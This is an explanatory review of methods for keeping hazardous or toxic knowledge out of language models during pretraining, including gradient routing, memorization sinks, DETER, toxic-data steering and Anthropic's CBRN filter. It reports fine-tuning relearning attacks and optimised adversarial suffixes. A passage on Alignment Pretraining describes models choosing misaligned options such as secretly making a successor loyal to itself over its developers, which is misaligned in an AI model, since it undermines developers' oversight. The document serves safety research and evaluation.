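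The corpus contained about 137 million tokens of biology. An attacker would therefore need about two-thirds as much biology text as the unrestricted model had trained on, which is strong evidence that SGTM did more than suppress the knowledge. The attack on the RMU model needed only a seventh as much text as the attack on SGTM.

SGTM's advantage over filtering is less clear. Its relearning budget is only 8% above the weak filter's, and the weak filter did far less damage to related sciences. Shilov and colleagues claim that SGTM offers a better trade-off because, across checkpoints saved throughout training, it had a higher loss on biology at any given loss on related sciences. This is a fair comparison of the methods, but some of the filtered checkpoints come from models that had not finished training.

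To check whether SGTM resisted the attack only because its model was weaker in general, they also attacked earlier checkpoints of the filtered models with about the same general loss as SGTM. SGTM lasted about as long as the weakly filtered checkpoint, but SGTM's loss on biology fell faster at the start. So some of the biology was probably easy to recover, while the rest took as long to relearn as if the model had never learned it.

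### Why repeated text becomes entangled

The same idea could help with the repeated passages that models memorize. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, trained small models on 20,000 children's stories plus 100 stories repeated 128 times. In a second dataset, they attached random strings of tokens to the repeated stories. They tried two methods for finding and switching off the neurons responsible for a memorized text. The better one removed the random strings with little damage to the model, but worked poorly on ordinary stories. Baluta and colleagues saw a similar difference in damage between unlearning random strings and unlearning ordinary sentences in a translation model.

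A single linear layer shows how this can happen. Let $x$ be the layer's input, $\delta$ the error signal at its output and $\eta$ the learning rate. One training step changes the weights by

$$\Delta W = -\eta\,\delta\,x^\top = -\eta\,\delta\,x_{\text{gen}}^\top - \eta\,\delta\,x_{\text{own}}^\top,$$

where $x_{\text{gen}}$ is the part of the input that the passage shares with other text and $x_{\text{own}}$ is the part peculiar to it. The model could memorize the passage through $x_{\text{own}}$ alone, but the training step uses both. For a natural story, $x_{\text{gen}}$ is large, so memorizing the story also changes weights that the model uses for ordinary language. Ghosal and colleagues prove, for a simplified linear network, that gradient descent doesn't arrive at the solution that keeps the two apart.

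Their first remedy resembled gradient routing. Repeated stories could change only a set of memorization neurons, and all other stories could change only the remaining neurons. The model learned more slowly because most of its neurons learned nothing from the repeated stories. Removing the memorization neurons also harmed the model's general ability, increasingly so as training went on. The two groups had trained separately but had always made predictions together, so each had adjusted to the other's contribution. SGTM's fourth step addresses the harm from removal, but not the slower learning. Its main weights never learn from labelled biology, which may partly explain why models trained with it do worse in medicine and chemistry.

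### A set of neurons for each passage

Ghosal and colleagues' solution lets the shared neurons learn from all the training data. In their small models, 70% of the hidden units in each MLP were shared, and the rest formed a pool of memorization sinks. Each passage had an identifier that selected 30% of the pool, so the same sinks became active whenever that passage returned. The passage could update these sinks as well as the shared neurons.

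Between repetitions of a passage, training on other text partly overwrites what the shared neurons memorized from it. The sinks are active on fewer passages, so they keep more of what they memorized. Once the sinks can predict the passage, little error remains to train the shared neurons on its details again. The shared neurons continue to learn general language patterns because these appear in many passages. After training, the developer removes all the sinks.

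In the small models, this raised the loss on the repeated stories from almost zero to about two-thirds of its level in a model that hadn't memorized them. It still worked when 10% of repetitions had the wrong identifier, but was much less effective at 50%.

Larger tests used models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 1 billion and 2 billion tokens. Most of the text came from the web, with a small set of repeated stories added. Removing the sinks closed at least half the gap between the loss on repeated stories and on new ones. The models predicted new stories at least as well as models trained on deduplicated data. A developer could therefore repeat useful text and keep some of the benefit, but much of the memorization remained. These tests didn't include attempts to extract the stories with adversarial prompts.

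This approach is better suited to removing individual passages than whole subjects. Shilov and colleagues tested a version of SGTM that closely resembles this approach on Wikipedia's biology articles, and found a worse trade-off than with filtering. One reason may be that shared neurons learn whatever many passages have in common, which is ordinary language in the case of repeated stories but includes biology in the case of biology articles.

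Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, extended the method to about 6 million Wikipedia articles, each with its own combination of sinks. When they turned off an article's sinks in a 1-billion-parameter model, the model lost facts found only in that article, kept facts that also appeared in other articles, and closely matched a model retrained without the article. In a separate test, they trained a model on web text and the Harry Potter books, then turned off the sinks for the books. The model relearned the books under fine-tuning about as slowly as one that had never seen them, whereas ten steps were enough to reverse ordinary unlearning.

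The articles share a pool, which makes permanent deletion harder. Each article uses 100 of the 8,000 sinks in a layer, chosen in effect at random. If a developer deletes the sinks of $k$ articles, the share of the pool that disappears is about

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{100}{8000}\right)^k.$$

That reaches one half at 55 articles, and the loss would affect every other article too. The tests avoided the problem by switching to the sinks of a similar article and leaving all the weights in place. A company could do the same on its own servers, but anyone who downloaded the weights could switch the original sinks back on.

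### Larger models

Roland and colleagues scaled up the approach for whole subjects. They added four small modules to each layer, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. Text on a subject always updates that subject's module and, in their realistic experiments, updates the main weights about half the time. With four modules, a developer can offer 16 combinations of subjects from one training run, whereas filtering would need a separate run for each combination.

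In models of up to 5 billion parameters, removing a module gave nearly the same results as filtering out its subject. A simpler method, which trained the main model without the four subjects and then added a LoRA adapter for each, also nearly matched filtering. Of the two methods, only the modules outperformed filtering when half of the labels were missing. The modules also worked better in combination than the adapters did. These two advantages are major reasons to accept the modules' extra complexity.

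These results don't establish whether SGTM would work on commercial models. The relearning attack was much smaller than those on the Wikipedia model, and the researchers measured only loss. Anthropic, some of whose researchers worked on the project, has not applied the method to any Claude model. It also warns that some hazardous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

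How large the removable part needs to be is another open question. *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, a forum post that favours the approach, warns that a model will store knowledge elsewhere if the part is too small. *LACUNA* (2026) gives some idea of the size needed. Its models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, could not reliably memorize a set of personal details when training could change only 1% or 2% of their weights, but they could at 5%.

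SGTM's designated weights were below that range, and its Wikipedia model was so poor at biology even before deletion that an ordinary model could have matched it with 85% less compute. This matters only to a developer who wants a full version for trusted researchers as well as the restricted model. A looser configuration, with more designated units and some shared weights, reduced the 85% to 30%, but deletion then removed somewhat less biology than filtering did.

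### Moving knowledge after pretraining

All these methods require the developer to choose which subjects or sources to isolate before training begins. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to isolate hazardous knowledge in a model that had already been trained. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them. They added eight experts to each layer, trained the router to send hazardous text to them, and allowed that text to update only the new experts and the router. Then they deleted the new experts and applied a light round of RMU to the remaining model.

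On the open model Qwen3.5-35B, accuracy on WMDP-Bio fell from 83.2% to 62.9% after the deletion and to 32.4% after RMU. The deletion alone left most of the knowledge in place. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 82.4% to 77.2%, mostly because of lower scores in biology and health.

Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 250 million tokens of general instructions with the life sciences removed. They put the removable experts back before fine-tuning, so that the experts could absorb what the model relearned, and deleted them again afterwards. They report that accuracy on WMDP-Bio rose only to 42.8%. A developer can do this before release, but someone who downloads the finished model doesn't have those experts. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the model without them, accuracy rose to 63.0%. The fine-tuning text contained little or no biology, so much of the knowledge must still have been in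 the released weights.

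## Training against unwanted knowledge during pretraining: DETER

SGTM keeps the target text in the training data and confines what the model learns from it to a few weights. In DETER, Glarou and Jaggi filter the target text out, then use some of it to train the whole model against the knowledge it contains. Their target domain is medicine, as in the token-filtering experiments, and their models have 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, which is about 2.3 billion tokens for the smallest and 20.6 billion for the largest.

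### One step in fifty

The training procedure has three parts:

1. A classifier scores every document in FineWeb-Edu for medical content. The highest-scoring documents, which hold 20% of the corpus's tokens, leave the training data.
2. The model trains on the remaining documents in the ordinary way.
3. Every 50 steps, the model also takes one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents, which hold 5% of the corpus's tokens.

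Leaving out the optimizer's adjustments, the ascent step changes the weights $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = +\,c\,\eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell_{\text{med}}(\theta),$$

where $\ell_{\text{med}}$ is the usual loss on a batch of medical text and $\eta$ is the current learning rate. The multiplier $c$ was 5 for most of the main models and 3 for the largest.

At the 20% cutoff, the filter caught 99% of medical documents in a test set, but its precision was only 45%. The 5% cutoff caught about half of them with 94% precision. Precision matters more for the ascent set than for filtering, because a harmless document in the ascent set trains the model to get that text wrong, while filtering one out only deprives the model of a little useful text.

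An ascent step takes about as much compute as an ordinary one, and DETER adds only about 2% to pretraining compute. It needs a third to a half more memory because it keeps separate optimizer states for ordinary training and for ascent. Each state holds running averages of past gradients, which optimizers such as AdamW and Muon use to set the direction or size of the next step.

In a 113-million-parameter model with gentler ascent than usual, sharing the averages raised the loss on PubMed articles by 10.99, compared with 0.47 for separate ones. Sharing added no resistance to fine-tuning, since both models needed about 1.6 times as much of it as a filtered model to recover. Almost all of the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of the attack. Sharing also did much more damage on biology abstracts, where it raised the loss by 25.60 instead of 0.57.

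### Why ordinary training limits the damage

Gradient ascent ruins finished models because it has no natural stopping point. Let $z$ be the score that the network gives the correct token before it converts scores into probabilities, and let $p$ be the resulting probability. Then

$$\frac{\partial(-\ln p)}{\partial z} = -(1-p).$$

Ordinary training raises $z$, and its push weakens as $p$ approaches 1. Ascent lowers $z$, and its push strengthens as $p$ approaches 0, so it is strongest on tokens the model has already unlearned. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. On the TOFU benchmark, their model's general usefulness quickly fell to zero and its answers turned into gibberish. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) proves that ascent can make both the weights and the gradients of simple feedforward networks grow without limit.

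Many newer methods avoid collapse by weakening the training signal as the target becomes improbable, but they may then stop too early. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen unlearning methods on three sizes of Llama model. In 41 of the 42 combinations, the correct token's score stayed closer to that of its strongest competitor than in a model never trained on the facts. Fine-tuning on twenty of the forgotten examples then restored much of the rest.

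DETER uses gradient ascent, whose updates don't fade, and relies on pretraining to limit the damage to other abilities. After each ascent step, the model takes 50 ordinary training steps on general text. If the ascent step has damaged grammar or arithmetic, the loss on that text rises and training repairs them. The filtered corpus contains little that would restore the medical knowledge. Pretraining therefore serves as the retain loss, and Glarou and Jaggi don't add a separate one.

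They offer a similar explanation only as a possibility, but one comparison supports it. They applied gradient ascent to a finished 521-million-parameter filtered model, using the same medical documents and a penalty for changing its predictions on other text. With similar damage to performance on general text, this model needed only about 5% more fine-tuning than filtering alone, while the DETER model needed 13.5 times as much. The finished model could undergo very little gradient ascent before its loss on general text rose too far.

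Glarou and Jaggi also tried six other forget losses when pretraining models with 113 million parameters. One stopped lowering a token's probability once it fell below that of a uniform guess, and others trained the model towards a weaker model's predictions. None gave as good a trade-off between resistance and general loss as plain gradient ascent.

### The relearning results

Glarou and Jaggi measured relearning budgets on PubMed articles, as Rathi and Radford had. For the main models, they tried learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.01 and kept the one that reached the unfiltered model's loss soonest. The best rate always fell inside that range. They attacked with Muon, which they had also used for pretraining, because AdamW was slower on these models.

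For comparison, they applied RMU to the filtered models, using as much medical text as the ascent steps had used. The table gives the number of PubMed tokens, in millions, that each model needed, averaged over three fine-tuning runs.

| Model size | Filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | DETER | DETER ÷ filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 3.1 |
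| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 4.1 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 | 13.5 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 | 20.4 |

DETER's lead grows with each increase in model size, even though the largest model had the weakest ascent. But the ratio in the last column is less precise than it looks. Each fine-tuning step used 40,960 tokens, so the largest filtered model recovered in two or three steps, and one step more or less would change the ratio considerably.

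The largest model trained on nine times as much text as the smallest, while the number of tokens needed to undo DETER rose about fivefold. As a share of pretraining data, the tokens needed therefore fell from about 0.017% to 0.010%. For filtering alone, the share fell much more steeply, from about 0.006% to 0.0005%.

### The cost to biology and general knowledge

The changes in loss below are for the largest size, before any attack, relative to the unfiltered model. For questions, loss is averaged over the tokens of the correct answer.

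| Method | General text | General questions | Biology questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 |
| Filtering, then RMU | +0.06 | +0.16 | +1.13 | +4.69 |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 |
| DETER | +0.01 | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 |

A rise of 0.59 in loss cuts the probability of a typical token in the right answer by almost half, and a rise of 4.09 divides it by about 60. The filter causes most of the harm to biology, and the ascent adds fairly little. DETER was the most selective of the four methods at this size. Its loss on biology rose only about a seventh as much as its loss on medicine, compared with about a third for either kind of filtering.

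The smallest DETER model was much less selective. Its loss on biology questions rose by 1.01, and its loss on biology abstracts rose slightly more than its loss on PubMed articles. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that small models, and larger ones early in training, may use the same internal features for medicine and other subjects, so that ascent damages both. Applying ascent only to the medical tokens in each document limited the harm to biology, but it also made the model easier to retrain.

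### Matching the loss without recovering the medicine

PubMed loss partly reflects writing style, so medical questions are a useful check on the relearning budgets. Glarou and Jaggi measured loss on these questions at the point where PubMed loss recovered, which the 521-million-parameter filtered model reached after 0.12 million tokens of fine-tuning. Its loss on the medical questions was 1.54 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 1.37 before fine-tuning. The fine-tuning had apparently taught the model to predict research articles without making it better at medical questions.

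Filtering had raised this model's PubMed loss by only 0.23, so there was little to recover. The DETER model's PubMed loss started 11.10 above the unfiltered model's. By the time the attack had closed that gap, the DETER model's loss on medical questions had dropped from 5.33 to 2.32 above the unfiltered model's, so the attack had undone a little over half of the damage to medical answers. The attack also made the model worse at general questions.

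In a longer attack, Glarou and Jaggi continued fine-tuning for 8 million tokens at 521 million parameters and 16 million tokens at the largest size. The DETER models stayed worse than the filtered models on medical questions to the end, by a wider margin at the larger size, but by then they were no worse than the token-filtered models. The largest token-filtered model caught up sooner than the smaller one.

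At the largest size, undoing DETER took nine times as many tokens as undoing token filtering, measured by PubMed loss, but an attacker who wanted medical answers and had 16 million tokens would have done about as well against either model. This weakens the case for DETER over token filtering, though each of these curves comes from a single fine-tuning run. A developer could also combine the two methods by removing medical tokens from the ordinary text and running ascent on the medical documents. Glarou and Jaggi suggest this combination but haven't tested it.

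### When should the ascent begin?

In their main experiments, Glarou and Jaggi used ascent steps from the start of pretraining. In a second set, they began the steps after 20% or 60% of the run. When they started later, they took the steps more often to keep the total number the same. They also adjusted the strength of the steps so that the models had similar losses on general text. Each cell shows the fine-tuning needed relative to filtering alone, with the rise in loss on biology questions in brackets.

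| Model size | From the start | From 20% | From 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 3.1 (+1.01) | 3.0 (+0.90) | 3.7 (+1.18) |
| 224 million | 4.1 (+0.73) | 6.1 (+0.72) | 6.8 (+0.96) |
| 521 million | 13.5 (+0.70) | – | 16.0 (+1.02) |

Starting at 60% of pretraining gave the most resistance at every model size, but also harmed biology performance the most. At 521 million parameters, starting from the beginning kept about 85% of that resistance, with clearly less damage to biology performance and slightly less to performance on general questions. Glarou and Jaggi conclude that an early start becomes more attractive as models grow.

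The biology results support this, because the gap between the earliest and latest starts widens steadily, from 0.17 to 0.23 to 0.32. The resistance results, however, show no steady trend. An early start kept 83% of the late start's resistance in the smallest model, 60% in the middle one and 85% in the largest, and each figure comes from one pair of pretrained models.

More frequent ascent steps alone don't explain the late start's advantage. When the smallest model took an ascent step every 20 steps from the beginning, its resistance was only 2.8 times that of filtering. But those ascent steps were little more than half as strong as the late start's, to keep the general loss similar. The result therefore doesn't settle whether it helps to concentrate strong ascent near the end of training, when ordinary training has less time to undo it.

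Rathi and Radford found that starting token filtering late made it much less effective, but their models trained on medical text until the filter came on. In DETER, the filter runs from the first step and only the ascent starts later. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same start times in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* and found that adding safety data after 20% to 60% of the run often gave the most robust models.

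### A few hundred papers

Even at the largest size, 51 fine-tuning steps brought the DETER model's PubMed loss down to the unfiltered model's. Those steps used 2.09 million tokens, equivalent to about 340 papers of the length that O'Brien and colleagues used in *Deep Ignorance*. Anyone able to fine-tune the model at all could do that much training. For a subject with plenty of public text, such as medicine, DETER is at most a minor obstacle. It could matter more for a subject on which an attacker can find few good documents, but the experiments didn't vary the quality of the attacker's text.

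Glarou and Jaggi also measured only how well the models predicted medical articles and exam answers. The unfiltered model used as the target has about a billion parameters and is itself a poor source of medical advice, so matching it is weak evidence of whether a model could help someone do harm. They targeted only medical knowledge and pretrained each model once.

Ascent could also work differently in larger models. Without a filter, DETER still made the smallest model harder to retrain, though with a worse trade-off. Glarou and Jaggi warn that a larger model might have enough capacity to learn medicine from ordinary text while keeping its loss high on the ascent set, so the knowledge would be suppressed but still present. A filter reduces the conflict between ordinary training and ascent by removing most of the medical text. For a real hazard, some documents would get past the filter, and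 ascent would counter what the model learned from them only if its effect extended beyond the documents in the ascent set.

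## Toxic text in pretraining can make toxicity easier to suppress

Filtering, SGTM and DETER are all based on the assumption that a model becomes safer as it learns less about the target domain. This assumption is less reliable when a developer wants to change a model's behavior rather than its knowledge. In several experiments, removing toxic or otherwise harmful text from the training data made models harder to control afterwards.

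### The cost of toxicity filters

In an early study, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on different selections of web text and other sources. They filtered for toxicity with the Perspective API, a classifier that scores text from 0 to 1 for insults, threats and obscenity. They removed documents that scored above a threshold, which they lowered in steps from 0.95 to 0.3. The strictest threshold left 61% of the web dataset C4.

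Models trained on the most heavily filtered text wrote the least toxic text, but they were also the worst at recognising toxicity. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned every model on labelled examples before testing recognition, but this didn't make up for what the filter had removed. Models trained on text from a reversed filter, which removed the least toxic documents, did best on every recognition test.

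The strictest filter also lowered scores on ordinary question answering by 2.7% on average, while the reversed filter raised them by 1.7%. Both filters shrank the training corpus, which may explain the drop but can't explain the gain.

### Adding 4chan to the training data

These tests measured the models' toxicity before any attempt to suppress it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, also measured it afterwards. They trained 1-billion-parameter OLMo models on a fixed amount of clean text from C4, plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an online forum known for unrestricted discussions. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, so the corpus grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models at each share.

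To see how clearly the models represented toxicity, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the activations of each attention head to separate toxic statements from harmless ones. On average, the classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate for the model with 25% 4chan data than for the clean model. The difference is small, but the 4chan model also had more heads whose classifiers were especially accurate, and the main suppression method uses only the heads with the most accurate classifiers.

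That method is steering, which changes a model's activations as it writes and leaves its weights alone. Li and colleagues chose the 30 heads with the most accurate classifiers. If $v$ is the direction that indicates toxicity in one head's activations $h$, steering replaces them with roughly

$$h' = h - \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The researchers also tried a prompt that asked for respectful, unbiased text. The Perspective API then scored the models' continuations of 3,000 prompts from each of two collections, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

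| Training text | Suppression | Toxigen prompts | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss on general text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Prompt | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Prompt | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
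| 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without suppression, the 4chan model was clearly more toxic than the clean model. But on Toxigen, weak steering made it less toxic than the clean model under strong steering, with much less damage to its general ability. The advantage was smaller on the other collection, where the 4chan model under medium steering had about the same toxicity and the same general loss as the clean model under strong steering.

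With steering, toxicity fell as the share of 4chan text in the pretraining data rose to 10%, then increased at higher shares, although it stayed below the level of the model trained without 4chan. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one, produced a similar pattern. After DPO, the Toxigen score was 38.9 with no 4chan, 27.5 at 10%, 26.9 at 15% and 29.3 at 20%. With ordinary fine-tuning on good answers, the score stayed between 37 and 40 regardless of the share.

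Li and colleagues advise developers to find the best share of toxic text by experiment, since 10% may suit only models and datasets of this size. The smallest share they added was 5%, and C4 had already gone through some filtering. The results therefore don't show how much control a developer would lose by filtering an ordinary web crawl with only a little toxic text.

The evidence on adversarial prompts is weaker. The researchers attacked the models with 200 harmful requests, each followed by a string of characters optimised to make the model comply. Without steering, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time on both models. Strong steering cut this to 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the 4chan model, but this difference of 15 requests could be due to chance.

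### Why a common concept is easier to shift

Li and colleagues' explanation is that a network has to represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. If $v_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, with length 1, they define its entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|.$$

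Moving the activations by $\alpha$ along $v_i$ also moves them by $\alpha\,(v_i \cdot v_j)$ along $v_j$. If the directions for toxicity and informal speech had a dot product of 0.8, moving the activations 10 units against toxicity would also move them 8 units against informal speech. With a dot product of 0.3, they would move only 3 units against informal speech.

One test of the idea used a toy network that had to represent 12 sequences in four dimensions. Sequences that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the others, and they became less entangled as they became more common. By analogy, a model that has seen little toxic text may represent toxicity along nearly the same direction as a more common feature, so steering the model away from toxicity would disturb that feature too.

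This explanation is less certain than the results it is meant to explain. Li and colleagues measured entanglement only in the toy network. In the language models, they measured how well classifiers detected toxicity, which is a different property. Strong steering also raised general loss more in the 4chan model (by 0.61) than in the clean one (by 0.28), although lower entanglement should have made the side effects smaller. This may be because the same strength setting moves the two models' activations by different amounts, but the paper's results don't show whether it does.

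### Behaviour and knowledge

Even if the explanation is right, it doesn't justify adding virology papers to make virology easier to suppress. Toxic text uses words that a model needs for other purposes. A model trained without 4chan data still learns the words in most insults and can combine them, which is why the clean model scored 41.4 on Toxigen. Filtering can't remove this ability, so the developer has to suppress it later, which works only if the model can distinguish toxic text from harmless text.

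Rathi and Radford taught a token-filtered model to refuse medical questions, which it could recognize by their unfamiliar medical words, but toxic text uses mostly familiar words. For example, "vermin" appears both in pest-control leaflets and in rants about immigrants, and a model needs examples of the rants to learn the difference.

Specialised facts differ from toxicity because a model can't assemble them from ordinary language, so filtering them out of the pretraining data leaves little to suppress. Adding text about a specialised subject might well make the subject easier to detect and disrupt inside the model, which is roughly how RMU and circuit breaking work. But it would also store thousands of facts in the weights, where fine-tuning could recover them. Adding toxic text has less of a downside, because a model trained without it could still be abusive.

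O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering gives lasting protection against precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data, but not against propensities such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests. Answering many real requests takes both. To explain how to make a poison, a model must know the chemistry and be willing to answer, and filtering may only prevent it from learning the chemistry.

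### Removing harmful text or rewriting it

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested this hypothesis for willingness to help. They scored web pages for harmfulness from 0 (safe) to 5 and pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the text. They then gave all the models the same instruction tuning, which included examples of refusals. Finally, they fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of maths problems, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. Each row from the third onwards adds to the one above it.

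| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded after maths fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| All pages | 38.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% |
| + rewritten pages that had scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| + refusals based on pages scored 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| + moral education | 20.0% |

Removing every page with any sign of harm made the model slightly more willing to help with harmful requests. Rewriting the pages worked better. In one rewrite, a page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The refusals were dialogues in which an assistant turns down a harmful request, and the moral education texts were articles, based on the same material, about why such requests are wrong.

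The table provides only limited evidence for keeping raw toxic text. The raw pages account for at most the five-point difference between the first two rows, and part of that difference may be due to useful text that the filter also removed. The larger gains came from showing the model a good response.

*Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) separates the effects of exposure and correction more directly, though only in fine-tuning. Epifano fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on a mixture of ordinary chat and bad medical advice. Training on such advice can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions too. Replacing a quarter of the bad answers with correct ones reduced this misbehaviour more than deleting them did. Rewording the answers while keeping the bad advice had no clear benefit.

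Maini and colleagues also tried a method closer to steering. During pretraining, they inserted a special marker at random points in harmful passages. When the finished model wrote an answer, a search procedure compared several possible continuations and discarded the half most likely to be followed by the marker. This reduced the success rate after maths fine-tuning to about 8%, compared with about 30% when they introduced the marker only during instruction tuning. Labelling harmful text during pretraining therefore made later suppression much more effective, as we would expect from Li and colleagues' account. However, anyone who downloads the model can generate text without the search.

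O'Brien and colleagues attacked two of these models, one trained on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, by fine-tuning each for 1,218 steps on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to this fine-tuning, but it was much more vulnerable to prompts that contained examples of compliance. By comparison, their filtered biology models were still behind the unfiltered model after 10,000 steps.

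That contrast fits the distinction between knowledge and propensities, but the two experiments differed in model size and training text. The scoring also mixed knowledge with propensity, because GPT-4o graded both whether a model tried to comply and whether it succeeded.

### When to introduce the safety data

Sam and colleagues used the same kinds of rewritten text, refusals and markers to study when to introduce them. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. Each model began with safe text only, and they introduced the safety data immediately, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never.

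The model trained only on safe text was the least safe before instruction tuning, which agrees with the earlier results. With ordinary text generation, models were safest both before and after instruction tuning when their safety data started 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining. After fine-tuning on maths problems, starting at about 20% was best. With the marker-based search, starting the safety data immediately was best at all three stages. However, the search resisted attacks with optimised strings much better in models whose safety data started at 20% or 60%.

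Linear classifiers also separated safe from harmful text most accurately in models trained on safety data from the start of pretraining, especially if that data included markers. The models with the clearest internal distinction therefore did not produce the safest ordinary output. A clear internal distinction seems to help most when a method such as steering or marker-based search uses it directly.

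Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may learn only shallow safety rules if it is trained on safety data before it has a good grasp of language. They didn't test this. Starting safety data later also reduces its total amount, but safety did not rise steadily with that amount, so quantity alone can't explain the results.

### Text about misbehaving AI

Filtering did help with another propensity, choosing misaligned actions. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) gave 6.9-billion-parameter models scenarios with two options, one of which was misaligned, such as secretly making a successor model loyal to the current model instead of its developers. Before post-training, a model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned option 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI reduced this to 31%.

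Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI, about 1% of the training text, raised the rate at which the model chose the misaligned option to 51%. But after identical post-training, that model chose it less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that the extra examples may have made the behaviour easier for post-training to target, as in Li and colleagues' experiments. However, adding such documents only late in training could leave the model more misaligned even after post-training.

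Adding documents in which an AI behaves well was the most effective approach, cutting the rate before post-training to 9%. Many of these documents describe an AI that considers the bad option and rejects it. As in the experiments on harmful requests, examples of the right response worked better than either filtering or raw bad examples. Tice and colleagues trained only one model for each condition, and they tested the models on choosing between two written options, which is very different from acting on them.

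### Does the suppression survive retraining?

Nobody seems to have tested whether the improved suppression from toxic pretraining data survives a relearning attack, in which someone tries to fine-tune the toxicity back into the model. Li and colleagues didn't. They built on earlier findings that post-training bypasses the mechanism behind toxic text without removing it, and that later fine-tuning can bring the toxicity back. Their proposal improves the bypass but leaves the mechanism in place.

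Someone with the weights could turn the steering off without retraining anything, leaving a model that scores 46.1 on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 31.2 for the clean model. DPO changes the weights, so its effect might last longer. The maths fine-tuning in the other experiments was a much milder test than training on toxic text. The most resistant models in those experiments had also learned from rewritten pages and refusals instead of raw 4chan posts.

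Researchers could take the DPO models pretrained on 0% and 10% 4chan data, fine-tune both on toxic posts, and count how many tokens it takes for each to become as toxic as it was before DPO. The 4chan model would probably take fewer, because it has already learned from similar posts. In that case, adding toxic text to pretraining might still suit a company that keeps its weights private, but it would be a poor safeguard for a model that anyone can download.

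## Filtering in developers' own models: Anthropic's experiment and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Most of the models discussed so far exist only for research. Companies that build commercial models have published much less about what they remove from their training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., August 2025) noted that some developers reported filtering for safety but none described how. Anthropic published a fairly detailed experiment later that month. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published test scores for a very large open-weight model with and without filtering.

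### Anthropic's filter for weapons knowledge

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, set out to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They compared several kinds of classifier:

| Classifier | How it judges a document |
|---|---|
| Prompted | Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads the document together with written rules about what counts as harmful |
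| Fine-tuned | A much smaller language model, trained on labelled examples, scores the document |
| Holdout loss | Two models read the document, and it counts as harmful if the one specialised in CBRN text finds it much easier to predict |
| FastText | A very cheap classifier scores the words and word pairs |
| Named entities | A program measures how densely terms from a list of dangerous names occur |

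The researchers had no labelled documents for comparing the classifiers, so they used Claude to write some. For the harmless documents, Claude answered chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. For the harmful ones, a version of Claude that doesn't refuse answered WMDP questions. The prompted classifier did best, with an F1 score of 0.96, and the fine-tuned one came second with 0.94. The prompted classifier used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which would have cost too much to run over a whole pretraining corpus, so the researchers scanned the corpus with the fine-tuned one.

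Chen and colleagues also added the prompted classifier, which had the highest F1 score on documents written by Claude, as a second filtering step. A model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on CBRN questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that real pretraining documents differ too much from the ones Claude wrote. If the second step was applied only to documents the first had flagged, it could only return text to the training data, and it may have returned the text that mattered for CBRN questions. A high F1 score on synthetic documents is therefore poor evidence that a filter will work on a real corpus.

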